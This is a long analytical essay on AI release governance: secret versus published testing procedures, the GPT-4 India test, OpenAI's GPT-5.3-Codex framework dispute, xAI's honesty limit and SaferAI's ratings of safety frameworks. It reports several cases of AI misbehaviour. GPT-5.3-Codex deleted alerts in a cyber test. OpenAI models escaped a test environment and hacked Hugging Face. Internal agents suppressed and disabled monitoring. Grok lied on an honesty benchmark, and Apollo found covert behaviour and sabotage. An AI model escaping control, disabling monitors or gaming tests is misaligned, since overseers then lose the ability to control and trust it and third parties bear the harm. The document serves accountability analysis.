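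Events in 2026 made the worry about political interference harder to dismiss. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model even though the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Transformer also relays a report that the Commerce Department dropped a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher as CAISI's director as he was starting the job. In June, according to CSIS, the government used an export-control order to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models. These episodes don't prove that anyone acted improperly, but an administration with licensing power could use that power to punish a company it disliked or help one it favoured.

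Supporters of public authority can propose ordinary administrative safeguards against its abuse: published criteria, written reasons, officials whom the president can't easily dismiss, and appeals to a court. These would make abuse harder but not impossible. Private control also carries a risk of bias, because a developer has a financial interest in every release it approves. People could also challenge a public decision made under these safeguards, which they mostly can't do with a developer's. Giving a government control over releases could make matters worse if it refuses to accept the safeguards.

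Delay is harmful too, because a model that helps attackers can also help defenders repair their software. A licensing agency could set deadlines for itself and concentrate on models with substantially new abilities. It could also adopt the European exemption for models similar to one already considered safe. But someone would have to judge similarity carefully, because a series of small improvements can add up to a dangerous one.

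The remaining objection is that rivals abroad won't wait. Hadfield and Clark take it seriously, but reject the claim that China doesn't regulate AI. One Chinese technical standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. This shows that China is willing to impose concrete tests, but not that it would stop a model with dangerous scientific abilities, because much of its AI regulation began as a way to control online speech.

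The competitive disadvantage a review creates depends on how long it takes. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading ones. A review of a few weeks would use up only part of such a lead, while one lasting a year could eliminate it. Governments can also apply the same conditions to foreign developers that want to sell in their markets, as the EU does. Regulatory markets might make this easier, because several countries could license the same private regulator while requiring different outcomes. None of these designs gives a government much control over a model whose weights are freely available from another country, and Hadfield and Clark concede that this problem needs other tools.

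## Whether a procedure outsiders cannot see can justify a release

The European Commission can confidentially read a developer's reasons for releasing a model, but the people who bear the risk can't, and in much of the world no official has a right to read them either. Outsiders usually have only the company's statement that its model passed. Even if the statement is true and the tests are excellent, how much it should reassure people depends on what they can work out about the procedure.

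### What a pass is worth

In a hypothetical example, an outsider who hasn't heard about any tests thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. The developer then announces that the model passed.

Suppose an outsider thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the developer then announces that it passed. The developer follows a fixed procedure, choosing its tests and pass mark in advance and sticking to them, and 20% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones pass. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 40 of those would pass, along with 720 of the 800 safe ones. So 40 of the 760 models that pass would be dangerous, and the announcement should lower the outsider's estimate from 20% to 5.3%.

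Now suppose that staff decide what the results mean after seeing them, and usually find a reason to go ahead. Under this discretionary procedure, a dangerous model passes 60% of the time and a safe one 98%, so a pass lowers the estimated probability that the model is dangerous only to 13.3%.

An outsider who can't see which of the two procedures the company uses, and thinks them equally likely, has to average their pass rates, which gives 9.6%.

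| | Fixed procedure | Discretionary procedure | Outsider who can't tell which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass, out of 200 | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| Safe models that pass, out of 800 | 720 | 784 | 752 |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if it passes | 5.3% | 13.3% | 9.6% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if it fails | 66.7% | 83.3% | 71.4% |

Secrecy therefore leads outsiders to trust a careful developer too little and a careless one too much. If the public were willing to accept an 8% chance of danger, the careful developer's model would qualify if people could see the procedure, but not if the company kept it private. The pass is also slight evidence that the company used the discretionary procedure. Lax procedures produce more passes, so the outsider should raise the probability of that from 50% to 54%.

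A careful developer has a reason to disclose how it tests its models. Silence would look suspicious if disclosure had no drawbacks, but it does, so outsiders can't assume that every quiet company is careless.

The result depends on the pass rates, not on whether someone wrote the rule down. A fixed test with weak elicitation could let through as many dangerous models as a lenient committee. In the example, discretion also blocks fewer safe models, 2% compared with 10% under the fixed rule. A company could get much of the benefit of judgement by letting staff block a model that passed the fixed test but not approve one that failed. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, which is optimistic, a model that passed both would have a 3.3% chance of being dangerous.

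Not even the developer knows the true pass rates, since no one has 200 dangerous models to try the tests on. Seeing the procedure only lets outsiders estimate those rates better. For example, they can check whether the testers used a version of the model that rarely refuses, or whether the company set the pass mark before it had a score.

Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, distinguishes evidence from assurance. A system card can only summarise a company's internal record, but readers should still be able to follow the steps from task to result, result to threshold, threshold to safeguards, and safeguards to the judgement about the remaining risk. Without those steps, a reported result works mainly as assurance.

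OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, an earlier model, rated its persuasion risk "medium". The card also explains that, by thresholds OpenAI had registered beforehand, the model's writing only "marginally" crossed from low to medium and its voice stayed at low. These details give readers grounds to argue that the label is too high or too low, which the word "medium" alone would not.

### Two releases with little to read

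On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google's safety framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which tracks how companies change or break their safety policies.

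The group asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson said that the company had also carried out "additional safety evaluations" and that these showed Deep Think was safe to release.

Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later with its own model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes it as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on this model. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) calls the upgraded Deep Think the technical foundation for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gives his suspicion some support but doesn't prove that the two used the same underlying model.

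ARC-AGI-2 doesn't measure dangerous abilities, so the jump is no sign that Deep Think could help someone build a weapon. But the jump was a good reason to run the dangerous-capability tests again, and Google may have done so. In the statement as Gallagher quotes it, the spokesperson doesn't name a test, a threshold or a score, so a reader can't tell how extensive the extra evaluations were. The claim is also a little weaker because Google didn't mention these evaluations in its first answer, as a company that had just finished a thorough new round of tests probably would have.

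Google had given a similar answer before. In April 2025 it told Fortune (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through "pre-release testing" and that a model card was "forthcoming", but a week later the card still hadn't appeared. Google DeepMind now publishes safety reports that it says contain the full results of its evaluations, so it can evidently disclose much more than it did in either exchange.

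DeepSeek published even less about V3.2, which it released in late 2025. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety evaluations in the model's system card. DeepSeek might have run some without disclosing them, but outsiders had "no way to know". *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) had already found that DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for an earlier model, R1.

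Google asked people to accept a reassuring conclusion, but DeepSeek's system card didn't offer one. An outsider who started at 20% has no reason to lower that estimate after reading the card, and might raise it slightly, assuming a company with good results would have mentioned them. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer piece, thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. If he was right, the release did little harm, but his guess wasn't based on DeepSeek's procedure.

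V3.2 also needed stronger evidence than Deep Think did, because DeepSeek published its weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can easily remove the safeguards, and DeepSeek can't take the copies back. Hashim compares this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that still circulates widely even though its distributors withdrew it after people found it could produce child sexual abuse material.

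Outsiders can test a model once it is released, which partly makes up for a missing report. Bowen and colleagues did this with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured dangerous knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly and complied with about half of the dangerous requests. The other three models complied with fewer than 15%. Bowen and colleagues present this as a demonstration, not a formal safety evaluation. Tests after release can expose a weak safeguard, but they don't reveal what the company knew when it decided to release the model.

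### The board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft

A company can also describe its procedure publicly without letting outsiders see whether anyone follows it. In 2023 Microsoft told the British government about a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI, using processes the two companies had set up in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or a later deployment, and their teams prepared detailed records of the risks and tests for the board to examine. Microsoft reported that the companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

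Its description of the board omits what happened in India. In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users there without clearance from the joint board, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The article summarises an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, which reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Microsoft had deployed the model in India before the board evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026).

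OpenAI's directors were also poorly informed. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from journalist Keach Hagey's book, reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell them about the India test. In winter 2022 he also told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

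These accounts call for some caution because Hagey relied on insiders and The New Yorker drew partly on memos by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who had both left OpenAI. They also place the blame differently. In Madhyamam's version, Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice, while Hagey concentrates on what Altman kept from the directors. But they agree that the India test took place without the joint board's approval.

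Microsoft's description of the board may have been accurate in what it covered, but a reader in 2023 could not have learned from it that someone had already bypassed the process. Even occasional bypasses make a procedure less protective than its rules suggest. If a developer with the fixed procedure in the example skipped it one time in ten and released the model anyway, the chance that a released model was dangerous would rise from 5.3% to 7.1%.

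Campbell didn't think the model tested in India posed a huge risk. She objected because OpenAI needed safety processes "we know are being followed reliably" before the technology became more powerful. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, took a similar position at the trial, Piedmont Exedra reports. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer testified that, if this was true, the board could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him, and the lawyers had asked him to assume those facts. Still, he judged the decision by how it was made rather than by its outcome, a standard most people would accept for a bank or a hospital.

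Schizer was describing what a chief executive owes to directors. Even if the joint board had approved the test, the Bing users in India, who didn't know they were taking part in it, would not necessarily have had a say.

### Four conditions from health insurance

The philosopher Norman Daniels and his co-author James Sabin studied another kind of private decision with serious effects on other people. In the 1990s, American managed-care organisations, which are private health insurers that also manage their members' treatment, had to decide which new treatments to cover. Reasonable people disagreed about how much priority the sickest patients should get, or when small benefits for many should outweigh a large benefit for a few. Since no principle that everyone accepted could settle these disputes, Daniels and Sabin looked for a procedure that could make the insurer's decision acceptable even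 to those who disagreed with it. Daniels, in *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status*, sets out four conditions:

- **Publicity:** the public can find out what the organisation decided and why.
- **Relevance:** the organisation relies on evidence, reasons and principles that everyone concerned can accept as relevant, even if they would weigh them differently.
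- **Revision and appeal:** people can challenge a decision, and the organisation can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- **Enforcement:** voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the organisation meets the other three conditions.

Daniels compares a public record of past decisions to case law, because people can use it to check whether the organisation treats similar cases alike. He also thinks it matters that those affected often cannot realistically go elsewhere. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, which applies the conditions to a hospital in Uganda, says more bluntly that "justice cannot abide secrets" where people's well-being is at stake.

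An insurer that refuses a benefit can put people at risk, as an AI developer can by releasing a dangerous model. Daniels notes that an insurer that covers screening less often exposes its members to extra risk on the promise that the money will do more good elsewhere. A developer similarly exposes a hospital to better-equipped hackers on the promise that the model's benefits are worth it. The developer's position is weaker, mainly because members of an insurance plan have joined a common scheme and share an interest in keeping it affordable, while the hospital has not joined any such scheme. The four conditions therefore look like a minimum for a release.

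An unpublished procedure at least partly fails the publicity condition. A company can still publish its decision and general reasons, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex, but readers cannot check whether it treats similar models alike without seeing the rule. Outsiders also cannot confirm whether the company meets the relevance condition. Staff can appeal internally, but outsiders can hardly challenge a pass mark they have never seen. Enforcement is still possible because a regulator or auditor could read the company's written rule and compare it with what the company did.

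An informal procedure has nearly the opposite problem. A company can be completely open that its chief executive asked a few trusted engineers and then decided, and it can publish their reasons afterwards. But it has no rule to publish, so nobody knows whether the next model will be treated the same way. Irrelevant reasons can also influence the decision more easily. An executive who wants to launch before a rival may sincerely feel that the model is ready, and nobody has to record the rival's launch as a reason. Insiders can change the decision in an afternoon, but outsiders have no procedure for asking them to, and a regulator would have almost nothing to enforce.

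An informal practice can still provide better evidence. When GPT-5.3-Codex deleted the alerts in OpenAI's cyber test, someone had to notice that the success was strange and decide what it meant. Checking the score against a pass mark would not have done that. Companies should want this kind of attention, but it justifies stopping to look again more than it justifies going ahead.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AI governance arrangements on a scale that is a little more lenient. It treats proprietary decision criteria as a sign of "strained" legitimacy, one step above the lowest rating, "failing". An arrangement fails if private actors make decisions without accountability to the affected population, or exercise something like governmental authority without democratic authorisation. Accountability is strained when information depends on self-reporting, and fails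 when no information reaches outsiders or nobody competent can act on it. On this scale, a developer that hides its cut-off scores but answers to a regulator would rate higher than one that publishes everything but answers to nobody.

Philosophers have also criticised the four conditions themselves. Rid argues in *Justice and procedure* that the relevance condition is too vague to identify a fair outcome. Daniels wants reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting health needs fairly, but people need a procedure precisely because they disagree about what is fair. The same difficulty arises when AI developers justify a release. A company might argue that revenue from the release will pay for safety research. Some people would accept that as a relevant reason, while others would see it as an excuse for putting them at risk.

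Rid suggests reading the framework as two steps, in which an independent standard of justice rules out some options and a fair procedure then chooses among the rest. This reading fits release decisions quite well. No procedure, however open, could justify releasing a model that the company knows will help people commit mass murder. In less extreme cases, reasonable people will disagree about how much danger the benefits can justify, and it matters a lot whether the company decided in a way that others could examine and challenge.

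She also thinks decision-makers must not be able to change or drop the requirements for their own convenience. A company that keeps a rule private can do this without anyone outside noticing. *The ethical canary* adds that people disagree about what a fair procedure requires, just as they disagree about substance, although several national and regional health authorities have adopted Daniels and Sabin's framework since the late 1990s. Meeting all four conditions would therefore not rule out reasonable objections, but a developer that met none of them would struggle to explain why the hospital should accept its decision.

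### Holding a model back

Private tests can justify withholding a model more easily than releasing one. In the worked example, a model that fails has at least a two-in-three chance of being dangerous under either procedure. The chance is higher if the procedure is lax, because staff who look for reasons to release a model rarely fail a safe one. An outsider can therefore take a bad result seriously without knowing much about how the company reached it.

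Companies have no general duty to sell what they build. A company that holds back a safe model by mistake bears much of the loss itself and can release the model later, but if it releases a dangerous model, other people bear much of the harm, and some of that harm may be permanent.

This reasoning assumes that the company held the model back because of the danger. It might also lack the computing power to serve many customers, or like the publicity, since calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises how capable it is. Withholding a model counts as an admission against interest only if the company loses something by doing so.

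Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is harder to classify because the company released it to some organisations and withheld it from everyone else. The restriction reduced the number of people who could misuse the model's hacking skills, but it also meant that Anthropic chose who could first use them to find and repair flaws. The foreign central banks that feared being left behind were refused something valuable, which is the situation Daniels and Sabin wrote their conditions for. The banks could fairly ask how Anthropic chose the recipients and how to get it to reconsider.

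Outsiders also have a stake in whether a published rule required a restriction like this one. If so, they can expect the company to restrict the next model with similar skills. Executives who restricted this model only because they thought it wise can decide differently next time without breaking a promise.

Withholding a model from the public does not remove the risk of theft or misuse if the company keeps using it. A developer that cites private tests as its reason for withholding a model has justified not selling it, but it would need to say more to justify running it on thousands of its own computers.

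### What has to stay secret

Developers have good reasons to keep some material private. A detailed biology test can be hazardous because it identifies the steps that would-be attackers find difficult, and the marking scheme may contain the solutions. Test questions also lose their value if they leak onto the internet, because they can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then score well because it was trained on the answers. A full description of a developer's safeguards would help people get around them.

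These reasons are strong, but each justifies hiding only certain details. A company can keep its questions secret and still disclose how many it asked, what score it treated as a warning, when it set that score, and who reviewed the result. OpenAI could have stated its cut-off scores for the GPT-5.3-Codex cyber tests without revealing any exploits. A company can also publish old questions once it has replaced them, so outsiders can judge how good its tests were a year or two ago.

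Security is a weaker reason for secrecy when a safeguard works only because attackers don't understand it. Samadi cites a Google DeepMind report on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. The report found that tests can give false confidence if the attackers in them don't adapt to the defence. Real attackers do adapt, so secrecy may delay them but can't make up for a poor safeguard.

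Redacted reports are the simplest remedy. California's SB 53 already requires companies to describe what they removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. Bowen and colleagues suggest that a company at least disclose whether a model exceeded the dangerous-capability thresholds it set in advance, which should be safe for almost any model. They would prefer companies to also consider publishing the raw scores, and to report tests both with and without safeguards. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be very capable, so reporting only refusals leaves out what would happen if the safeguards failed.

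Partial disclosure can restore most of the confidence in a passing result that outsiders lose when the procedure is secret. Suppose the outsider in the example reads a redacted report and raises their estimate that the procedure is the fixed one from 50% to 90%. Their estimate of the chance that a model that passed is dangerous then falls from 9.6% to 6.2%, close to the 5.3% they would reach after reading everything.

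Companies could also prove that they wrote a rule before they saw the result, without revealing the rule. Before testing began, a developer would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its procedure, which is a short code calculated from the document. In practice, nobody can alter the document without changing the code. An auditor given the full text later could recalculate the code and confirm that the pass mark had not changed. This would cost almost nothing, but it would not show whether the pass mark was sensible.

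Some details are too dangerous to publish, and the best remedy for those is to disclose them confidentially to someone outside the company. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice already send unredacted reports to the AI Office, and Bowen and colleagues want government institutes to test models without their safeguards under strict security. The public then has to trust the officials who see this information. That is still an improvement if the officials have no stake in the release, and a bigger one if they can stop it, because someone with public authority has then seen the actual reasons and can reject them. The hospital can't appeal against a report it has never read, but it can ask its representatives why their regulator accepted the risk.

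Confidential disclosure does little to justify an informal procedure, because the company has no written rule to disclose. When it makes the decision, it could record its reasons, including commercial ones, along with any staff objections, and give that record to the regulator. But this would sacrifice some of the speed and frankness that make informal judgement attractive, and executives might be tempted to hold the real discussion off the record.

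## Whether developers follow the procedures they publish

When a company publishes a rule, outsiders can compare it with what the company does. In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required, which OpenAI denied. The dispute was about a few lines in a table, and nobody outside the company had the authority to settle it before the release.

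### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The dispute concerned one of the framework's requirements for a model rated High in cybersecurity, which is that large-scale internal deployment must have safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards should stop the model from deceiving the company or sabotaging its work while staff use it.

The system card describes the safeguards against misuse at length but has much less on internal use. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its models for five months, but the monitors didn't check actions before the model took them, so they could not prevent harm. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

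OpenAI had already given its defence in a note in the same section. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could be read as requiring misalignment safeguards for every model rated High in cybersecurity. It said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do that.

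The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. According to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), it added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a weaker predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

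Four passages in the framework bear on who is right.

| Passage in the framework | Reading that favours OpenAI | Reading that favours its critics |
|---|---|---|
| For High cybersecurity, misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" | The requirement covers only models that could cause the risk described beside it | Large-scale internal use is the only condition |
| Beside it, the risk that a model with long-range autonomy could bypass OpenAI's controls | A model without autonomy doesn't pose this risk, so it doesn't need the safeguards | The description gives the purpose of the safeguards, not a condition for using them |
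| Under long-range autonomy, a misalignment safeguards report for any model rated High or Critical | The entry concerns only models with long-range autonomy | Every model rated High needs the report |
| "Lack of Autonomous Capability", in a list of claims that could support safeguards against a misaligned model | The list is only illustrative | OpenAI has to argue this claim in the report, so it can't be a reason to skip the report |

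OpenAI relied on the second passage and used its phrase "in conjunction with" in the company's note. The company has a fair point that safeguards should match the risk they address. But the requirements column already contains conditions, such as external deployment for the misuse safeguards, so a condition about autonomy would naturally have gone there too. The third passage is unclear, because the framework presents the report as a "potential response" to autonomy. The fourth is harder for OpenAI to explain. Overall, the text supports the Midas Project's reading, though not beyond doubt.

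Others read it the same way. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, but qualified this with "probably". After the release, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion. OpenAI had promised "clearer operational guidance" when it introduced that version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

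The two readings differ mostly on who has to prove what. On the critics' reading, OpenAI could still have argued that the model lacked autonomy, but it would have needed to make that case in a Safeguards Report. On OpenAI's reading, it could go ahead as long as it had no evidence of autonomy. That test is much easier to pass, especially for a company that admits it does "not currently have robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy. OpenAI was also inconsistent. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that ability, but it did not take the same precaution with autonomy.

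The evidence in the system card was mixed. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, the federal testing body, found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But in Irregular's tests, the model often gave up or asked for hints, and it failed all the hardest ones. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low but non-zero rates of covert behaviour. The model also scored 0.88 out of 1 on a set of Apollo's sabotage tasks, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on inability. These were short tasks in which testers told the model to sabotage another model, so they are weak evidence about autonomy. OpenAI didn't have the tests to show that its view of the model was right, though it may have been.

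California has not publicly resolved the dispute. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Its later actions concern the Hugging Face hack and other security incidents. At the end of September it subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November the state sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), and neither is a claim under SB 53 for breaking a framework.

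The lawsuit concerns whether OpenAI's conduct matched its public statements. California alleges that the company misled people about the safety of its testing, and wants a court to order changes, take away profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

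### Interpreting a rule after the result

In a 1717 sermon, Bishop Benjamin Hoadly argued that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law is its real lawgiver. OpenAI had that authority over its framework in February 2026. It wrote the rule, learned that the model had crossed the cyber thresholds, and then explained what the rule meant. Even a sincere company would find it hard to keep a finished product from influencing how it interprets an inconvenient rule.

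OpenAI could have clarified the sentence in November 2025, when it wrote in the system card for *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* that it expected models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". If it had published the narrower reading then, critics could still have called the rule too weak, but they would have had little reason to suspect the company of choosing the reading to fit the result.

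A company can also avoid scrutiny by reinterpreting its procedures instead of amending them. SB 53 requires a company to justify an amendment, but a company that says it is only explaining what the text always meant can argue that it has changed nothing. Readers who relied on the text's ordinary meaning still lose a protection.

Any company's rules will sometimes need interpreting, and a literal reading can defeat a rule's purpose. In contract cases, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. The same approach would suit safety frameworks, because the public had no part in drafting them and bears much of the risk. Under that approach, OpenAI would have applied the stricter reading to GPT-5.3-Codex and changed the wording for later models.

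A precise rule doesn't prevent the problem either, as xAI's case shows. Gallagher, whose organisation made the accusation, reports that xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that was mostly placeholders. A more complete version followed in August, six months late. It barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. One week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that benchmark.

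xAI's reason was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. Someone who uses a coding model may care less about its honesty in conversation than about whether the code works. But Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model acts on a user's behalf. A coding agent that lies about what it has changed can do more damage than a chatbot that lies about its opinions. Gallagher's account of the rule includes no exception for coding models, and a company that wanted one could have written it a week earlier.

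xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. The company may have made the model more honest, or it may have adjusted it until it passed this particular test. A result one point below the limit can't show which.

The numerical limit did make the problem easy to see. The 71.9% result was clearly above 50%, so xAI could only argue about which models the limit covered. Google similarly defended Deep Think by saying that its tests of an older model still applied. In all three cases, the company said it had not broken the rule because the rule didn't require what critics thought it did.

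A company could instead announce that it is departing from a rule and explain why. That would be more honest if the rule was badly written, and it would let readers judge the reason. But since SB 53 took effect, such an announcement could be an admission that the company broke the law. The law makes companies take their frameworks more seriously, but it also gives them a reason to defend doubtful interpretations of their own rules.

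### The question OpenAI didn't answer

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* (2026) reports that several safety experts thought the models might have reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity, and the other was a more capable model it used only internally. At Critical, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

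A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build working zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's makers, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

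Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that "a plain reading" would put the models at Critical, because they had worked independently over a weekend and chained several zero-day exploits. He also thought this reading could be disputed, because it was unclear whether the exploits covered "all severity levels", and the definition might require a more serious kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

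The hack doesn't establish the first route, because a single attack can hardly show that a model can break into many critical systems. The second fits better because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, which suggests at least as much independence as the definition requires. But OpenAI would still have to decide whether the target was hardened and whether the strategy was new. The text leaves this question more open than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, and the incident was serious enough that OpenAI owed the public an answer.

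OpenAI didn't say at the time whether the models met the Critical standard. When Fortune asked, a spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said that the company was conducting a review, with outside advisers and oversight from its board's safety committee, and would publish a technical report afterwards. Investigating before classifying a model is reasonable, but the duty to halt depends on the classification, and only OpenAI can make it. Until it decides, the company can keep developing the model without breaking its promise, so a delay has the same practical effect as a finding that the model doesn't meet the standard.

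OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. The 2025 version doesn't specify which safeguards would be enough at that level, so finding that a model had reached it would have meant stopping until someone worked them out. Karnofsky described a very similar pressure at Anthropic.

The July hack also reopened the February dispute. The models reportedly operated independently for days, so OpenAI could no longer easily say that its systems lacked long-range autonomy. If they had it, even OpenAI's narrow reading seemed to call for misalignment safeguards. The company might have replied that a test isn't a "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase it would also get to interpret.

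According to the Associated Press's account of California's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disputed safeguards were supposed to prevent this kind of failure, though the report doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous in February.

### Grading the promises

The most detailed comparison of safety frameworks comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same twelve companies that METR lists on 65 weighted criteria, which are based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist and is scored from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention the subject, to 100%, if the framework covers it to the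 highest standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and what measurements would show it has reached that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks the decision-makers. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

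| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
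| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median overall score is 18%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues compare a young industry with ones that have managed severe risks for decades. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, so most could do much better by adopting provisions that other companies already have. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. One caveat to the ranking is that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Another is that the rating covers Anthropic's policy before the 2026 rewrite.

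The rating measures what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, and left out system cards and internal practice, because a framework contains lasting commitments, while a system card may describe something a company did once. They acknowledge that the rating could therefore be too low for a company with careful staff and a short document, and too high for one that ignores a detailed document. Their example is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

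Even as a measure of promises, the rating is limited, because a company can score well for having capability thresholds and still set them so high that it detects a dangerous ability too late. The rating does indicate how easily outsiders could catch a breach, though. Stelling and colleagues found many commitments too vague for readers to determine whether the company had kept them. OpenAI has the second-highest score and has also faced one of the best-documented accusations. The two are compatible, since a detailed framework gives critics more to check.

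### Why nobody knows how often companies break their rules

Companies follow many of their published procedures. OpenAI promises in its framework to publish information about its safeguards for any model beyond the High threshold, and it did so for GPT-5.3-Codex, including unflattering results. The system card reports 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block content it should have blocked, and that the UK's AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to develop a single method that often got around the safeguards. Anthropic adopted stronger biological safeguards in 2025 before it was sure that its rules required them.

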